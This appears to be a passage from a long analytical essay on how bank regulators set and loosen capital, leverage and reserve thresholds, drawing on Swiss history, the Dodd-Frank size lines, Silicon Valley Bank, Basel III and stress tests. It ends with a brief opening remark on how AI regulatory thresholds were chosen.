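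*Securitization without Risk Transfer* (2013), by Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez, found that banks had moved assets off their balance sheets but kept most of the risk. When investors stopped buying the commercial paper in August 2007, most of those who already held it got their money back, and the banks took the losses. Mariathasan and Merrouche summarise the study as showing that banks designed their guarantees to reduce capital requirements, and that banks with less capital tended to do this more.

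Business can also move outside a rule's reach without anyone hiding anything. For years British regulators set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank and changed it from time to time. These minimums applied to British banks and to foreign banks' British subsidiaries, which are separate companies. They did not apply to foreign banks' branches, which are part of the parent and come under its home supervisor. Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek, in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (2014), found that banks facing a higher requirement cut their lending and that foreign branches then lent more, offsetting about a third of the reduction.

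The regulated banks did what the regulator wanted, and the branches broke no rule. But a British regulator trying to slow a credit boom would have got two thirds of the expected effect, and some of the lending would have moved to banks whose capital the regulator did not control.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, whose criticisms of the Basel Committee appear above, worked at the Bank of England in the 1970s. The Bank's economists had found a stable statistical relationship between interest rates, incomes and the amount of money people held. When the Bank abandoned direct limits on lending in 1971, this relationship suggested that the Bank could control the growth of money by changing interest rates. But broad money grew by about a quarter a year in 1972 and 1973, much faster than the relationship predicted.

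The old relationship had depended on banks not competing hard for deposits, but under the new system they did. When market interest rates rose, banks raised their deposit rates too, so people had little reason to move their money elsewhere. In 1975 Goodhart drew the general lesson that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

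The better-known version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Goodhart's own version is narrower and concerns the relationship between something the authorities can observe or control and something they care about. A threshold on a proxy depends on this kind of relationship.

Internal risk models are the clearest example of Goodhart's law in banking, and Behn and colleagues compare their findings to it. A bank's estimates of default predicted actual defaults reasonably well while the bank used them only for its own decisions, but less well once they also determined how much capital it had to hold. Window dressing is another example, since a quarter-end balance sheet is a fair sample of the quarter only if banks don't prepare for the date. Conduits are a third, because they weakened the connection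 between the assets on a bank's balance sheet and the losses it might have to bear. The British branches resemble the original monetary episode, because the regulator could still influence the banks it supervised, but total lending no longer followed those banks as closely.

Goodhart's law has little to do with banks that stay below $10 billion. These banks really are smaller, and a supervisor can infer about as much from their size as before, even though the threshold has changed how many banks the rule covers. Goodhart's law would apply only if banks made up for their lost growth by taking more risk per dollar, but the studies of the $10 billion line found mainly slower growth until banks were ready to cross.

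### Evasion and compliance

A bank can change its behaviour because of a threshold without evading it. The practical test is whether its risk has fallen as the measured figure has improved. If the small bank sells business loans and buys government bonds, its capital ratio rises because it could lose less. The ratio may rise by the same amount if the bank changes only the risk weight on its loans, but it could still lose as much as before.

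American guidance on commercial property lending produced mostly the first kind of response. In January 2006 regulators told banks with high concentrations of these loans to tighten their controls. *Assessing Targeted Macroprudential Financial Regulation* (Bassett and Marsh, 2016) found that banks above the guidance's thresholds then expanded this lending more slowly than their own condition or the economy could explain. Their household lending grew faster, however, so some of the risk may have moved there.

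Bunching is harder to classify because its classification depends on the purpose of the size limit. If legislators wanted closer supervision of banks whose failure would do wide damage, a bank that chooses to stay below the limit has partly met that purpose. The Cleveland Fed regards some bunching as a normal result of stricter rules for larger banks. Hou and Warusawitharana also found that the assets of banks above $250 billion had fallen sharply relative to the American economy since the crisis. They could not show that regulation caused the fall, but they considered it good for stability.

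A policy can produce both compliance and evasion in the same loans. Basel II was meant to steer banks towards safer borrowers by requiring less capital against loans to them. In Germany, banks that adopted their own risk models increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to banks that did not. The increase was largest for firms with low estimated default rates, as the Basel Committee had intended, but these were also the firms whose risk the banks understated most. The new loans were at least as risky as loans under the older approach, and banks held significantly less capital against them.

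## What happened when important firms could not meet the limit?

A bank that misses a threshold and cannot get around it has to raise capital, shrink, or persuade the regulator to change the rule. Small banks seldom persuade the regulator. But when the banks that fall short hold a large share of a country's deposits, the regulator may find it easier to change the rule than to enforce it. Swiss regulators faced this situation from the late 1950s.

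### The Swiss rule of 1934

Switzerland passed its first national banking law in 1934, after the Depression had brought two big banks close to default. The government told parliament that it was "difficult or even impossible" to fix one ratio of capital to liabilities for all banks, but the ordinance implementing the law set ratios anyway. The experts who prepared it thought capital should depend on the riskiness of a bank's assets, but they also thought nobody could measure that, since "it is not like reading the temperature on a thermometer". As a substitute, they used the type of bank and its share of mortgages and government securities, which they considered safer than other assets.

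Amrein's *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* shows that officials had checked possible ratios of 5 to 15 percent against the banks' accounts for 1932 and found that most banks would comply. This was norming, half a century before the American capital rules Posner described. The banks hardly objected. The supervisor, the Federal Banking Commission, soon concluded the requirements were too low and proposed raising them, but gave up when the banks would not agree.

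Foreign money then flowed into Switzerland, and the big banks grew faster than their capital. In the 1960s their assets rose by 18.3 percent a year and their capital by 15.2 percent. The Swiss measured compliance by a coverage ratio, a bank's actual capital divided by its required capital. For the big banks as a group, coverage fell from 105.7 percent in 1957 to 95.5 percent in 1958 and 84 percent in 1960. The three largest, Union Bank of Switzerland, Swiss Bank Corporation and Credit Suisse, together made up about a quarter of the banking market, and all three fell short of the requirement around this time.

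The commission had little power over the banks. It could fine a bank no more than 20,000 francs, its criminal complaints often dragged on until they expired, and it could not withdraw a licence until 1971. It therefore granted the banks exceptions. The banks did not shrink, but they did sell new shares, and Union Bank doubled its paid-up capital within seven years.

### Counting hidden reserves

In 1957 the big banks and the Swiss Bankers Association asked the commission to count hidden reserves as capital and to require less capital against liquid assets. A bank builds hidden reserves by keeping profits out of its published accounts, for example by recording assets at less than they are worth.

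The banks argued that their business had become safer, because they held fewer large industrial investments and had spread their foreign lending more widely. They said liquid assets carried almost no risk, so creditors would lose no protection. They also warned that the foreign money might leave again, leaving banks that had raised capital to match it with too much. They pointed out that shares were their most expensive source of funds.

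The Swiss National Bank, the central bank, opposed extensive use of hidden reserves. The commission hesitated, then sided with the big banks. Its representatives argued that without a change they would have to keep granting exceptions. They also thought temporary inflows were driving the need for capital, and they wanted to spare the banks even larger share issues. At a meeting in December 1959, the parties agreed that hidden reserves could make up 15 percent of required capital. The commission described this as a temporary measure.

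A bank that needed 100 million francs of capital and had 84 million could now count up to 15 million more that it already owned, and report coverage of 99 percent. When the new ordinance took effect in 1961, the big banks' coverage rose from 84 to 108 percent. Amrein attributes about half of the increase to hidden reserves and the rest to new shares. Without the hidden reserves, coverage would have been about 96 percent, and the big banks as a group would still have been in breach.

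The commission refused a request for more in 1963. In 1967 the bankers' association asked for 30 percent and got 25. When the government revised the ordinance again in 1971–72, the association bypassed the commission and went to the finance minister, Nello Celio. The commission now opposed any further weakening, and its experts proposed a limit of 80 percent, but Celio removed the limit. The government publicly said that the revisions had made the solvency rules stricter, referring to a new minimum of 2 million francs for founding a bank, which did not affect existing banks.

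The banks had a reasonable case for counting hidden reserves, which can absorb losses as well as published ones. The Basel Accord later allowed hidden reserves in tier 2. But depositors could no longer check a bank's coverage from its accounts, and by 1974 the big banks had more hidden reserves than paid-up share capital. Amrein estimates that the banks would have had to be 15 to 35 percent smaller under the old definition. A stricter rule might also have helped the National Bank, which spent those decades trying to keep foreign money out, mostly without success.

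American regulators instead exempted the 17 largest banking groups from the 1981 minimums. They said these banks were too complex for a common number, but contemporaries suspected that the banks would have fallen short. The figures support this suspicion, since the average capital ratio at banks with over $5 billion in assets was below 5 percent from 1972 to 1984. However, regulators seem to have relied on informal pressure, and the banks issued large amounts of new capital. The exemption lasted less than two years, while the "temporary" Swiss allowance grew for more than a decade.

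### The $50 billion line

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress subjected banks with at least $50 billion in assets to stricter capital and liquidity rules, Federal Reserve stress tests, and a duty to plan for their own failure. The legislative record offers little reason for choosing $50 billion over $40 billion or $100 billion.

Critics soon attacked the threshold. Blaine Luetkemeyer, a Republican congressman from Missouri, called it arbitrary and proposed replacing it with an assessment of each bank's size, complexity and links to other firms. In 2014 Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor in charge of bank regulation, suggested raising it to $100 billion because the burden on smaller banks seemed out of proportion to the danger they posed. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the Act is named after, also came to think the threshold was too low. He said he had reached that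 view before he joined the board of Signature Bank, a New York lender, in 2015.

Banks that expected to cross the threshold also wanted it raised, and some had been limiting their growth to stay below it. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked the Senate Banking Committee to raise the threshold, arguing that the bank's business was low-risk. SVB served technology start-ups and had about $40 billion in assets.

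In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, with votes from both parties, but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to banks above $100 billion. In 2019 the Fed sorted large banks into four categories and eased many requirements for those between $100 billion and $250 billion, an approach it called "tailoring".

### Silicon Valley Bank

SVB had $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 and $211 billion two years later. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, the bonds it meant to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than its accounts showed, almost as much as its equity of $16 billion. Its reported capital ratios were still comfortably above the required minimums, because the bank did not have to count those losses.

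In March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold and said it needed new capital. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the deposit insurance limit. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, customers withdrew $40 billion the next day and were expected to ask for another $100 billion the day after, when California's regulator closed the bank. The two sums together were more than four fifths of its deposits.

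Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led a review that appeared seven weeks later and blamed the bank's managers first. But the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from the review also found that tailoring had impeded supervision by lowering standards, adding complexity and encouraging a less assertive approach. The review attributed this to both the 2018 law and the Fed's own choices. According to a passage of the review quoted by Fortune (2023), stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

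The liquidity rules are the best evidence for that cautious conclusion. The older version would have required SVB to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. The Fed's staff estimated that the bank would have been about 9 percent short in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. To correct the shortfall, SVB would have had to change its balance sheet before the run, although no such rule assumes that most deposits will leave in two days.

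The evidence on capital and stress tests is weaker. If SVB had been required to deduct its losses on bonds available for sale, its capital would have been about $1.9 billion lower, but its much larger losses were on bonds it meant to hold to maturity. Its first Fed stress test was not due until 2024, and an earlier test might not have exposed the problem, since the harshest scenario for 2022 kept short-term interest rates near zero.

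Within weeks, Michelle Bowman, another member of the Fed's board, rejected the review's account of tailoring. Central Banking's *Fed's Bowman defends regulatory 'tailoring'* reports that she also called for an independent investigation. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) made the related argument that examiners already had considerable powers and needed to direct them at a bank's main risks.

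Bowman later succeeded Barr and commissioned the investigation herself, hiring the consulting firm Starling. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* justifies it on the grounds that internal staff did the first review quickly and with a limited scope. Bowman presented the preliminary findings in September 2026. According to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable* (Once, 2026), Starling concluded that supervisors knew, or should have known, about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022. Examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to act and be wrong, and they were unsure who had the authority to decide. Bowman said that tailoring had not caused the delays.

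The two reviews agree that examiners hesitated but disagree about why. Senators argued in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that Randal Quarles, the vice chair who oversaw tailoring, had set out to change the culture of supervision and succeeded. Starling cleared Quarles, and Bowman noted that he had left the post in October 2021, before the weaknesses were most apparent. His departure is a weak defence because a culture can outlast the person who shaped it.

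Even if Starling is right about the delays, the looser liquidity rules may still have mattered, because a rule change can weaken a bank while its examiners are slow for some other reason. The new review is also hard to assess because the Fed has not released the full report, and *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary version as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. Barr had favoured tougher rules and Bowman had defended tailoring, so each oversaw a review that supported a position they already held. On the available evidence, the 2018–19 changes probably made SVB weaker, but nobody has shown that it would have survived without them.

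### From a 16 percent increase to a cut

In July 2023, four months after SVB failed, American regulators proposed rules to complete Basel III, which bankers call the "endgame". The proposal would have limited banks' use of their own risk models, extended tougher requirements to banks with at least $100 billion in assets, and made those banks count unrealised losses on available-for-sale bonds against their capital. The regulators estimated that it would raise the common equity required of the affected groups by 16 percent.

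Banks campaigned hard against the Basel III endgame proposal. Some of their objections had substance, including that it required them to hold capital against trading and operational risks that the Fed's stress tests already covered. In 2024 the Fed outlined a version that would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by 9 percent, but it never took effect. In December 2025 nearly all the Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee urged regulators not to restrict credit unnecessarily (*Committee Republicans Call for Balanced Approach to Basel III Endgame Capital Rules*, 2025).

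The agencies, under new leadership, started again with a new proposal in March 2026. Its risk-based approach would apply only to banks in the top two of the Fed's four categories (Debevoise 2026). These are the giant global banks and others with at least $700 billion in assets or a large cross-border business, so a bank like SVB would not be covered. ISDA (2026), the derivatives industry's trade body, called the proposal a constructive step and asked for further changes to the treatment of trading.

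The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* calculates that this proposal and other recent rules would together reduce required tier 1 capital by 5.6 to 7.9 percent, depending on the type of bank. That figure covers more rules and uses a broader measure of capital than the earlier estimate of a 16 percent increase, but the direction has clearly reversed. The endgame rules were still not final on 1 December 2026, when Bowman testified that she expected to finish them shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

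### The leverage ratio and the British benchmark

Regulators have loosened the supplementary leverage ratio, a version of the leverage ratio that counts some off-balance-sheet commitments. The minimum is 3 percent, and the largest American banking groups also had to hold a 2 percent buffer. Under this rule, a bank needed as much capital for a Treasury bond as for a business loan, and critics said this discouraged banks from trading Treasuries when markets were under strain. In 2020 regulators excluded Treasuries from the calculation as an emergency measure, then let the exclusion lapse a year later.

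A rule adopted in November 2025 sets each group's buffer at half of its risk-based surcharge for global importance. A group with a 2 percent surcharge and $1 trillion of exposures used to need $50 billion of tier 1 capital under the leverage rule and now needs $40 billion. Few groups can pay out the difference, because they must also meet risk-weighted requirements that are often higher. The Fed estimates that overall requirements for the groups would fall by less than 2 percent, with larger reductions at the banks they own, according to Markets Media.

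Bowman said in October 2026 that banks were using the extra room to hold more Treasuries (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). If so, the old limit was restraining them, as its critics had said. It is too early to know how the banks will cope with losses.

In December 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also lowered its benchmark for tier 1 capital across the British banking system, from about 14 to about 13 percent of risk-weighted assets. The committee said average risk weights had fallen, some banks had become less important to the system, and risk measurement had improved. Britain's largest banks had just passed the Bank's stress test.

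Falling risk weights are the weakest of these reasons. If the average weight on £100 of loans falls from 50 to 40 percent, the capital required by a 14 percent ratio falls from £7 to £5.60. Lowering the ratio to 13 percent cuts it further, to £5.20. If the weights are accurate, the first reduction already accounts for the loans being safer.

### How to tell a recalibration from a retreat

Regulators should sometimes loosen a threshold. A number chosen with little evidence may well be too strict, and regulators should not keep it only because it is already in place. But a regulator that gives in to powerful banks will also call the change a recalibration, so outsiders have to judge the change by how it was made.

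| Change | Were banks in breach? | Who wanted it? | What was new? | What moved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss hidden reserves, 1961 | Yes, including the largest | The big banks, against the central bank's advice | Growth from foreign deposits, and the banks' claim to be safer | Mainly the definition of capital |
| American size line, 2018 | No, but many faced costs above it | Banks, legislators of both parties, some regulators | Experience of the costs at mid-sized banks | The number |
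| American leverage buffer, 2025 | No | Banks and regulators | A larger Treasury market and the strains of 2020 | The number |
| British benchmark, 2025 | No | The regulator, while the government pressed for growth | Changes in banks and in risk measurement | The number |

A regulator facing a breach has a reason to loosen the rule whether or not it was too strict, so the timing of a change matters. In the 1940s, the Swiss commission considered its requirements too low. It changed its mind when the largest banks were struggling to comply and it had few ways to make them. This timing is not conclusive, because Swiss Bank Corporation first asked for relief in 1955, before the big banks as a group fell short, and a breach can reveal a real flaw in a rule.

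A request from the banks does not settle the matter either, since they know better than anyone what a rule costs them. The request counts for more when people with nothing to gain agree with it, so Tarullo's support for a higher size threshold was better evidence than Becker's. But new evidence has to support the size of a change as well as its direction, and Tarullo had suggested $100 billion, while Congress chose $250 billion.

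Changes of definition need the closest attention because they can make a bank look stronger while its capital stays the same. Regulators could publish the ratio under both the old and new definitions for a few years. The Swiss would then have seen coverage of 108 percent under one definition and roughly 96 percent under the other. A new definition can also make a rule stricter, as the 2023 proposal on unrealised losses would have done.

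By these tests, the Swiss changes were mostly a retreat, especially the removal of the limit in 1972, which the supervisor opposed. The British change looks most like a recalibration, although one of the reasons given for it is doubtful. The American size threshold was probably too low, but Congress raised it further than the arguments for change justified.

Some threshold changes would be easier to judge if regulators chose the method for making them in advance. The Fed is preparing a proposal to update the fixed-dollar thresholds in its own regulations every five years. *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that banks hope regulators will tie the triggers for tougher capital rules to economic growth. If Congress had tied the $50 billion threshold to growth in 2010, it would have reached about $70 billion in 2018, and anyone who wanted $250 billion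 would have had to justify the rest of the increase.

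## Did the thresholds make banks and countries safer?

Loosening a threshold does harm only if the threshold was protecting someone. Just before the financial crisis, the capital rules seemed to be working very well. Goodhart (2013) recalls in *Global Macroeconomic and Financial Supervision* that, by the official ratios, banks in rich countries looked better capitalised in 2006 and 2007 than they had in decades. Investors also charged record low prices to insure major banks' debt against default.

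### Which ratio predicted failure?

*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech by two Bank of England officials, examined about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 later needed government help or an official wind-down. Their risk-weighted capital ratios did not differ significantly from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance.

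Among some 8,500 mostly small American banks, by contrast, the risk-weighted ratio helped predict which 442 would fail, but the leverage ratio did not do so reliably. Haldane and Madouros offered two explanations. American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, so some may have complied while moving into riskier assets, which would show up only in a risk-weighted ratio. Alternatively, small banks' risks may be easier to weigh.

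Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) found a similar reversal among 76 large banks. The leverage ratio was the better predictor in most of the world, but the risk-weighted ratio was better in North America, where regulators had enforced both. This fits Goodhart's law, although they warn that the regions also differed in other ways. The Clearing House, which represents large banks that wanted a looser leverage rule, likewise argues in *TCH Publishes Research Note on Shortcoming of the Leverage Ratio* (2016) that leverage rules reward risk-taking, and notes that many banks with excellent leverage ratios failed. But Smith (2020), in *The leverage ratio*, concluded that introducing the requirement does not seem to have led to the excessive risk-taking critics feared.

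Which ratio better predicts bank failure may also depend on timing. An earlier version of Mariathasan and Merrouche's study of risk weights covered 589 banks in 16 countries. For banks under Basel II, the risk-weighted ratio at the end of 2005 helped predict failure, while the leverage ratio did not. For ratios measured a year later, when trouble was more visible, the reverse was true. They infer that risk weights are informative until banks come under stress and start to manipulate them. The dates fit this explanation only loosely, since most banks could not use their own models for ordinary loans until 2007 or later.

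The economist John Kay argued in *The law that explains the folly of bank regulation* that complex ratios fail because banks will always adapt to them, and that governments should reform the structure of banking instead. Results from Buckmann and colleagues suggest the less drastic remedy of using several ratios at once. They searched for the thresholds that would have caught 85 percent of the banks that failed while raising the fewest false alarms. The combined test flagged a bank if it fell below any one of the three thresholds. The stable funding ratio compares a bank's deposits and other lasting funding with the amount of such funding its long-term assets require.

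| Measure | Threshold if used alone | Threshold if used with the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 5.00% | 4.15% |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | 9.04% | 5.52% |
| Stable funding ratio | 109% | 76% |

The combination gave fewer false alarms than any single measure at hit rates this high, and each threshold could be looser. But at hit rates below 80 percent, the leverage ratio alone did just as well. Three thresholds are also easier to overfit to a small sample than one. Haldane and Madouros found that a model with five indicators, estimated on only 100 American banks, predicted other banks' failures worse than assuming the same risk for every bank.

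Choosing the better predictor, the leverage ratio, still left open where to set the threshold. Basel III set the minimum at 3 percent, but Haldane and Madouros calculated that about 4 percent would have minimised errors of both kinds, missed failures and false alarms, and that guarding the largest banks against failure would have taken more than 7 percent.

All these tests measure how well a proxy predicts trouble, not whether the rule based on it reduces risk. If a minimum ratio forces weak banks to raise capital, they will look more like strong ones, and the ratio may predict trouble less precisely because the rule has worked. To test the rule itself, researchers have to compare what happens before and after it changes.

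*The Stringency and Complexity of Post Crisis Bank Regulation* (Ellis, Giannetti and Jotikasthira, 2026) uses a language model to rank regulatory changes in 21 economies from 1995 to 2025 by how tightly they constrained banks and how hard they were to operate. SRISK, an estimate of how much capital banks would lack if markets fell steeply, dropped by roughly 22 percent over two years after changes that were both strict and complex. After strict but simple changes, the improvement faded within a year, perhaps because banks found ways around them. Lending to the private sector did not shrink in either case. The study is preliminary and SRISK does not count actual bank failures, but the results are hard to reconcile with Haldane and Madouros's case for simplicity.

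### Did reserves predict which countries were hit?

The IMF's *Debt- and Reserve-Related Indicators of External Vulnerability* (2000) compared the reserves of 19 emerging economies in June 1997 with how badly the Asian crisis hit them over the next six months, measured by the fall in each country's currency and its loss of reserves. Reserves relative to imports explained 4 percent of the differences in how badly countries were hit, reserves relative to broad money explained 9 percent, and reserves relative to short-term debt explained 32 percent. The staff offered these figures as illustrations, since a few extreme cases can change them greatly.

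*External Vulnerability in Emerging Market Economies* (Mulder and Bussière, 1999) reached the same ranking with more formal tests on the crises of 1994, 1997 and 1998. It recommends reserves equal to short-term debt for countries with a modest current account deficit and a currency that is not badly overvalued. This supports the Guidotti-Greenspan rule for those countries, but a country that fails either condition needs more reserves. IMF staff also treated reserves equal to short-term debt as a starting point for analysis.

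The crisis of 2008–09 was a better test, because it began in the United States and reached most other countries from outside at about the same time. Frankel and Saravelos (2011), in *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?*, first reviewed 83 earlier studies to avoid choosing their indicators with hindsight. Reserves were a statistically significant predictor in 50 of them, more than any other indicator. They then measured the damage in 2008–09 in six ways, including lost output, falling share prices and whether a country turned to the IMF for help. Countries that entered the crisis with more reserves consistently suffered less.

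Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel had tried more than sixty possible indicators for the same crisis and found none that worked consistently. Frankel and Saravelos think this is because Rose and Spiegel used calendar years, while the worst of the crisis ran from September 2008 to March 2009. That is plausible, since a full year's figures mix the crisis with the boom before it or the recovery after it. But it also means Frankel and Saravelos's own result depends on a period chosen after the event.

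On balance, the evidence supports holding reserves, but its support for any particular threshold is much weaker. Frankel and Saravelos's count treats reserves relative to GDP, to broad money and to short-term debt as one indicator. A finding that more reserves mean less damage also does not identify a point at which danger begins. The rules don't deserve much credit for the reserves that countries held in 2008 either, since by 2009 most emerging economies had more than any of the traditional rules required.

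### Capital and the severity of crises

In *Bank Capital Redux*, Òscar Jordà, Björn Richter, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor assembled bank balance sheets for 17 advanced economies going back to 1870. They found no sign that countries whose banks had more capital relative to their assets had fewer crises. Rapid credit growth predicted crises much better. But after a crisis, economies with better capitalised banks recovered faster, because lending resumed more readily.

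Capital may still prevent some crises, even though higher capital is not associated with fewer of them. Creditors and regulators may demand more capital where they see more risk, which would hide a protective effect. But if capital mainly makes crises less severe, the Basel Committee's cost-benefit study missed the main benefit, because it treated the cost of each crisis as fixed.

Suppose a country has a 4 percent chance of a crisis each year, and extra capital cuts the cost of a crisis from 63 to 53 percent of a year's output. Even if crises remain just as frequent, the extra capital saves an average of 0.4 percent of output a year. The study puts the cost of each additional percentage point of capital at 0.09 percent of output, so the saving would cover about four more points.

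### Bank capital after 2009 and the shock of 2020

Large banks have more capital than they did in 2008. According to Chatham House, core equity at the largest European banks rose from an average of 9.1 percent of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2008 to 16.5 percent in the third quarter of 2020. At North America's global banks, it rose from 12.5 to 14.3 percent. The rules were probably not the only cause, since after 2008 creditors had their own reasons to prefer banks with more capital.

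The pandemic tested these banks in 2020, when output in many countries fell faster than at any time since the Second World War. No large American or European bank failed. But governments paid wages and guaranteed business loans, central banks bought huge amounts of bonds, and supervisors restricted dividends. Without that help, far more borrowers would have defaulted, so the episode is weak evidence of how much loss the banks could have absorbed alone.

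Some of the strain appeared outside the banks. Ellis and colleagues report that leverage limits had led banks to trade fewer corporate bonds and that mutual funds had taken over part of this role. When investors pulled money out of the funds in early 2020, some of these bonds became very hard to sell until the Federal Reserve intervened.

### What a cliff edge does

Banks also had a reason not to use the capital they had. Under the first two Basel accords, a bank that fell below the minimum risked its reputation and ultimately its licence. This made the minimum a cliff edge, meaning a threshold with no consequences for a firm just above it and severe ones for a firm just below.

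Robertson's town had this problem because its last cab could never leave the rank. In the same textbook, quoted by Goodhart, Robertson compared a legally required reserve to an "iron ration which you must not touch even in the throes of starvation". A bank that kept close to the minimum and faced an unexpected demand for cash would have to break the law or declare itself insolvent, even though most of its reserves were still in the vault.

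The problem is worse when every bank suffers the same shock. Suppose ten banks each have $8.5 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, and the minimum ratio is 8 percent. Each writes off $1 billion of business loans. Each bank still has $7.5 billion of capital, but its ratio falls to 7.6 percent. To get back to 8 percent without new capital, each must cut its business loans by another $5.25 billion. Businesses lose more than $50 billion of credit during a downturn, although no bank is close to insolvency.

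Goodhart argues that banks generally kept only a thin margin above the required ratio. Regulators set the requirement higher than the capital a bank would choose for itself, so shareholders saw any extra capital as a waste.

### A buffer that banks may use

Basel III is meant to tighten restrictions gradually as a bank's capital falls, rather than all at once at a single threshold. Above the 4.5 percent minimum is a 2.5 percent conservation buffer. A bank that dips into the buffer must retain a larger share of its earnings the further its capital falls, which limits what it can spend on dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. For a bank that earns $1 billion, the limits are as follows.

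| Common equity ratio | Share of earnings the bank must keep | Most it can pay out |
|---|---|---|
| Above 7% | None | No limit under this rule |
| 6.375–7% | 40% | $600 million |
| 5.75–6.375% | 60% | $400 million |
| 5.125–5.75% | 80% | $200 million |
| 4.5–5.125% | 100% | Nothing |

*Banks' regulatory risk tolerance* (Juselius, Ponte Marques and Tarashev, 2025) studies how 17 American and 17 euro-area banks responded to the new system. It estimates the margin each bank aimed to keep above its full requirement, including buffers. On average, this margin fell by 2 percentage points after the crisis, so banks' capital ratios rose by a quarter less than they would have if margins had not changed. Milder penalties for a small breach are one likely reason. The requirements had also become more expensive to meet, and margins tended to shrink more at banks whose requirements had risen most.

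This complicates Goodhart's account, because the older, harsher penalties apparently gave banks a reason to stay further above the minimum. Whether the change made banks safer depends on whether they are willing to use the buffer. A bank that keeps 3 points above an old-style minimum can lose 3 points before it is in breach. A bank that keeps 1 point above a 2.5-point buffer can lose 3.5 points, but only 1 if it treats the top of the buffer as the real minimum.

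In 2020 most banks seem to have treated their capital buffers as part of the minimum. Supervisors publicly encouraged them to draw on the buffers, but the Basel Committee's 2021 review of the pandemic found that most had kept their ratios well above both minimums and buffers. Many had no need to go lower because public support was generous, but others were evidently holding back. Jose Berrospide, Arun Gupta and Matthew Seay, economists at the Federal Reserve, found that American banks close to their buffers cut credit to small and medium-sized firms by more than banks with room to spare, although the buffer was supposed to let them keep lending. Juselius and colleagues cite several studies that blame the limits on payouts and the expected reaction of markets. Investors take a suspended dividend as a sign that a bank is in trouble, even if the official penalty is mild.

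### A ladder of sanctions

Goodhart (2013), in *Ratio controls need reconsideration*, would go further than the conservation buffer. He proposes a low threshold at which officials would remove a bank's managers and shareholders and begin to wind it down. Above that point, penalties would become steadily harsher as capital fell, but a bank could drop below the higher thresholds and still recover.

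The United States has had a ladder of thresholds like this since 1991. A bank whose total capital falls below 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets must submit a plan to restore it and faces limits on its growth. Further restrictions follow as capital declines, and once tangible equity is down to 2 percent of total assets, regulators must normally close the bank within 90 days. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the system in 2011 after hundreds of bank failures. It found that the ladder had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund, largely because reported capital falls only after loans have gone bad. Adding steps makes a threshold less abrupt, but the steps still come too late if they depend on a measure that lags behind the problem.

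### Stress tests

Stress tests are meant to solve the problem of late figures by estimating how much capital a bank would have left after hypothetical losses. If a bank has a capital ratio of 10 percent and would lose 4 points in an imagined recession, the supervisor judges it on the remaining 6. In the first American test, in 2009, supervisors found that ten of 19 large banking groups needed about $75 billion more capital in total. The government made public money available to any that could not raise it privately. Goodhart considers annual stress tests regulators' best chance of dealing with a weak bank in time, partly because no chief executive will volunteer that the bank's strategy has failed.

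Goodhart judges stress tests by whether they miss banks that soon collapse. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, comfortably passed the European test of July 2011 but needed a government rescue that October. The Federal Reserve's 2022 test would probably have missed Silicon Valley Bank's exposure to rising interest rates too. Supervisors may also avoid testing scenarios in which their own policies fail. Goodhart gives a break-up of the euro as an example.

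Publishing the results also makes failure dangerous unless someone is ready to provide capital, because investors lose confidence in any bank that fails. Goodhart suspects that banks and supervisors therefore manage the outcome. Banks set their resources at the level they expect to need, and supervisors choose a shock that fails a predetermined set of banks, "not too many, nor too few". If he is right, this is norming again, with the choice hidden in the scenario instead of stated in a ratio, since supervisors can lower the requirement by assuming a milder recession.

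### What an arbitrary number can still achieve

A threshold can be useful without being set at exactly the right level. A common floor of 7 or 9 percent would have stopped the race to the bottom in capital standards about as well as 8 percent did. Such a floor also leaves more capital in the system in a crisis, and the long-run evidence suggests this speeds recovery.

A threshold can also prompt closer scrutiny, as the Comptroller's 65 percent line for criticized assets did in the 1970s. Its value then depends on what action follows. If Starling is right that Silicon Valley Bank's examiners already had enough information to act, another warning would have helped only if it had required someone to do so.

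Wherever regulators set a threshold, they cannot guarantee that a bank just above it is safe, or make capital usable in a crisis if everyone punishes the bank that uses it. Robertson's answer to the second problem was that financial rules, like rules in war, are "made to be broken on occasion", and that their purpose was to ensure that nobody broke them without good reason. A regulator who takes that view has to decide in advance who may approve a breach, and publicize this enough that investors do not take an approved breach as a sign that the bank is collapsing.

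## How were the AI thresholds chosen?

Bank regulators can test a capital ratio against records of which banks failed. The people who set the first AI thresholds had no such record, because no AI model had yet caused a catastrophe. Legislators mostly chose quantities they could count, such as computation and revenue. Developers described worrying capabilities first and worked out later how to measure them.

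### Compute thresholds

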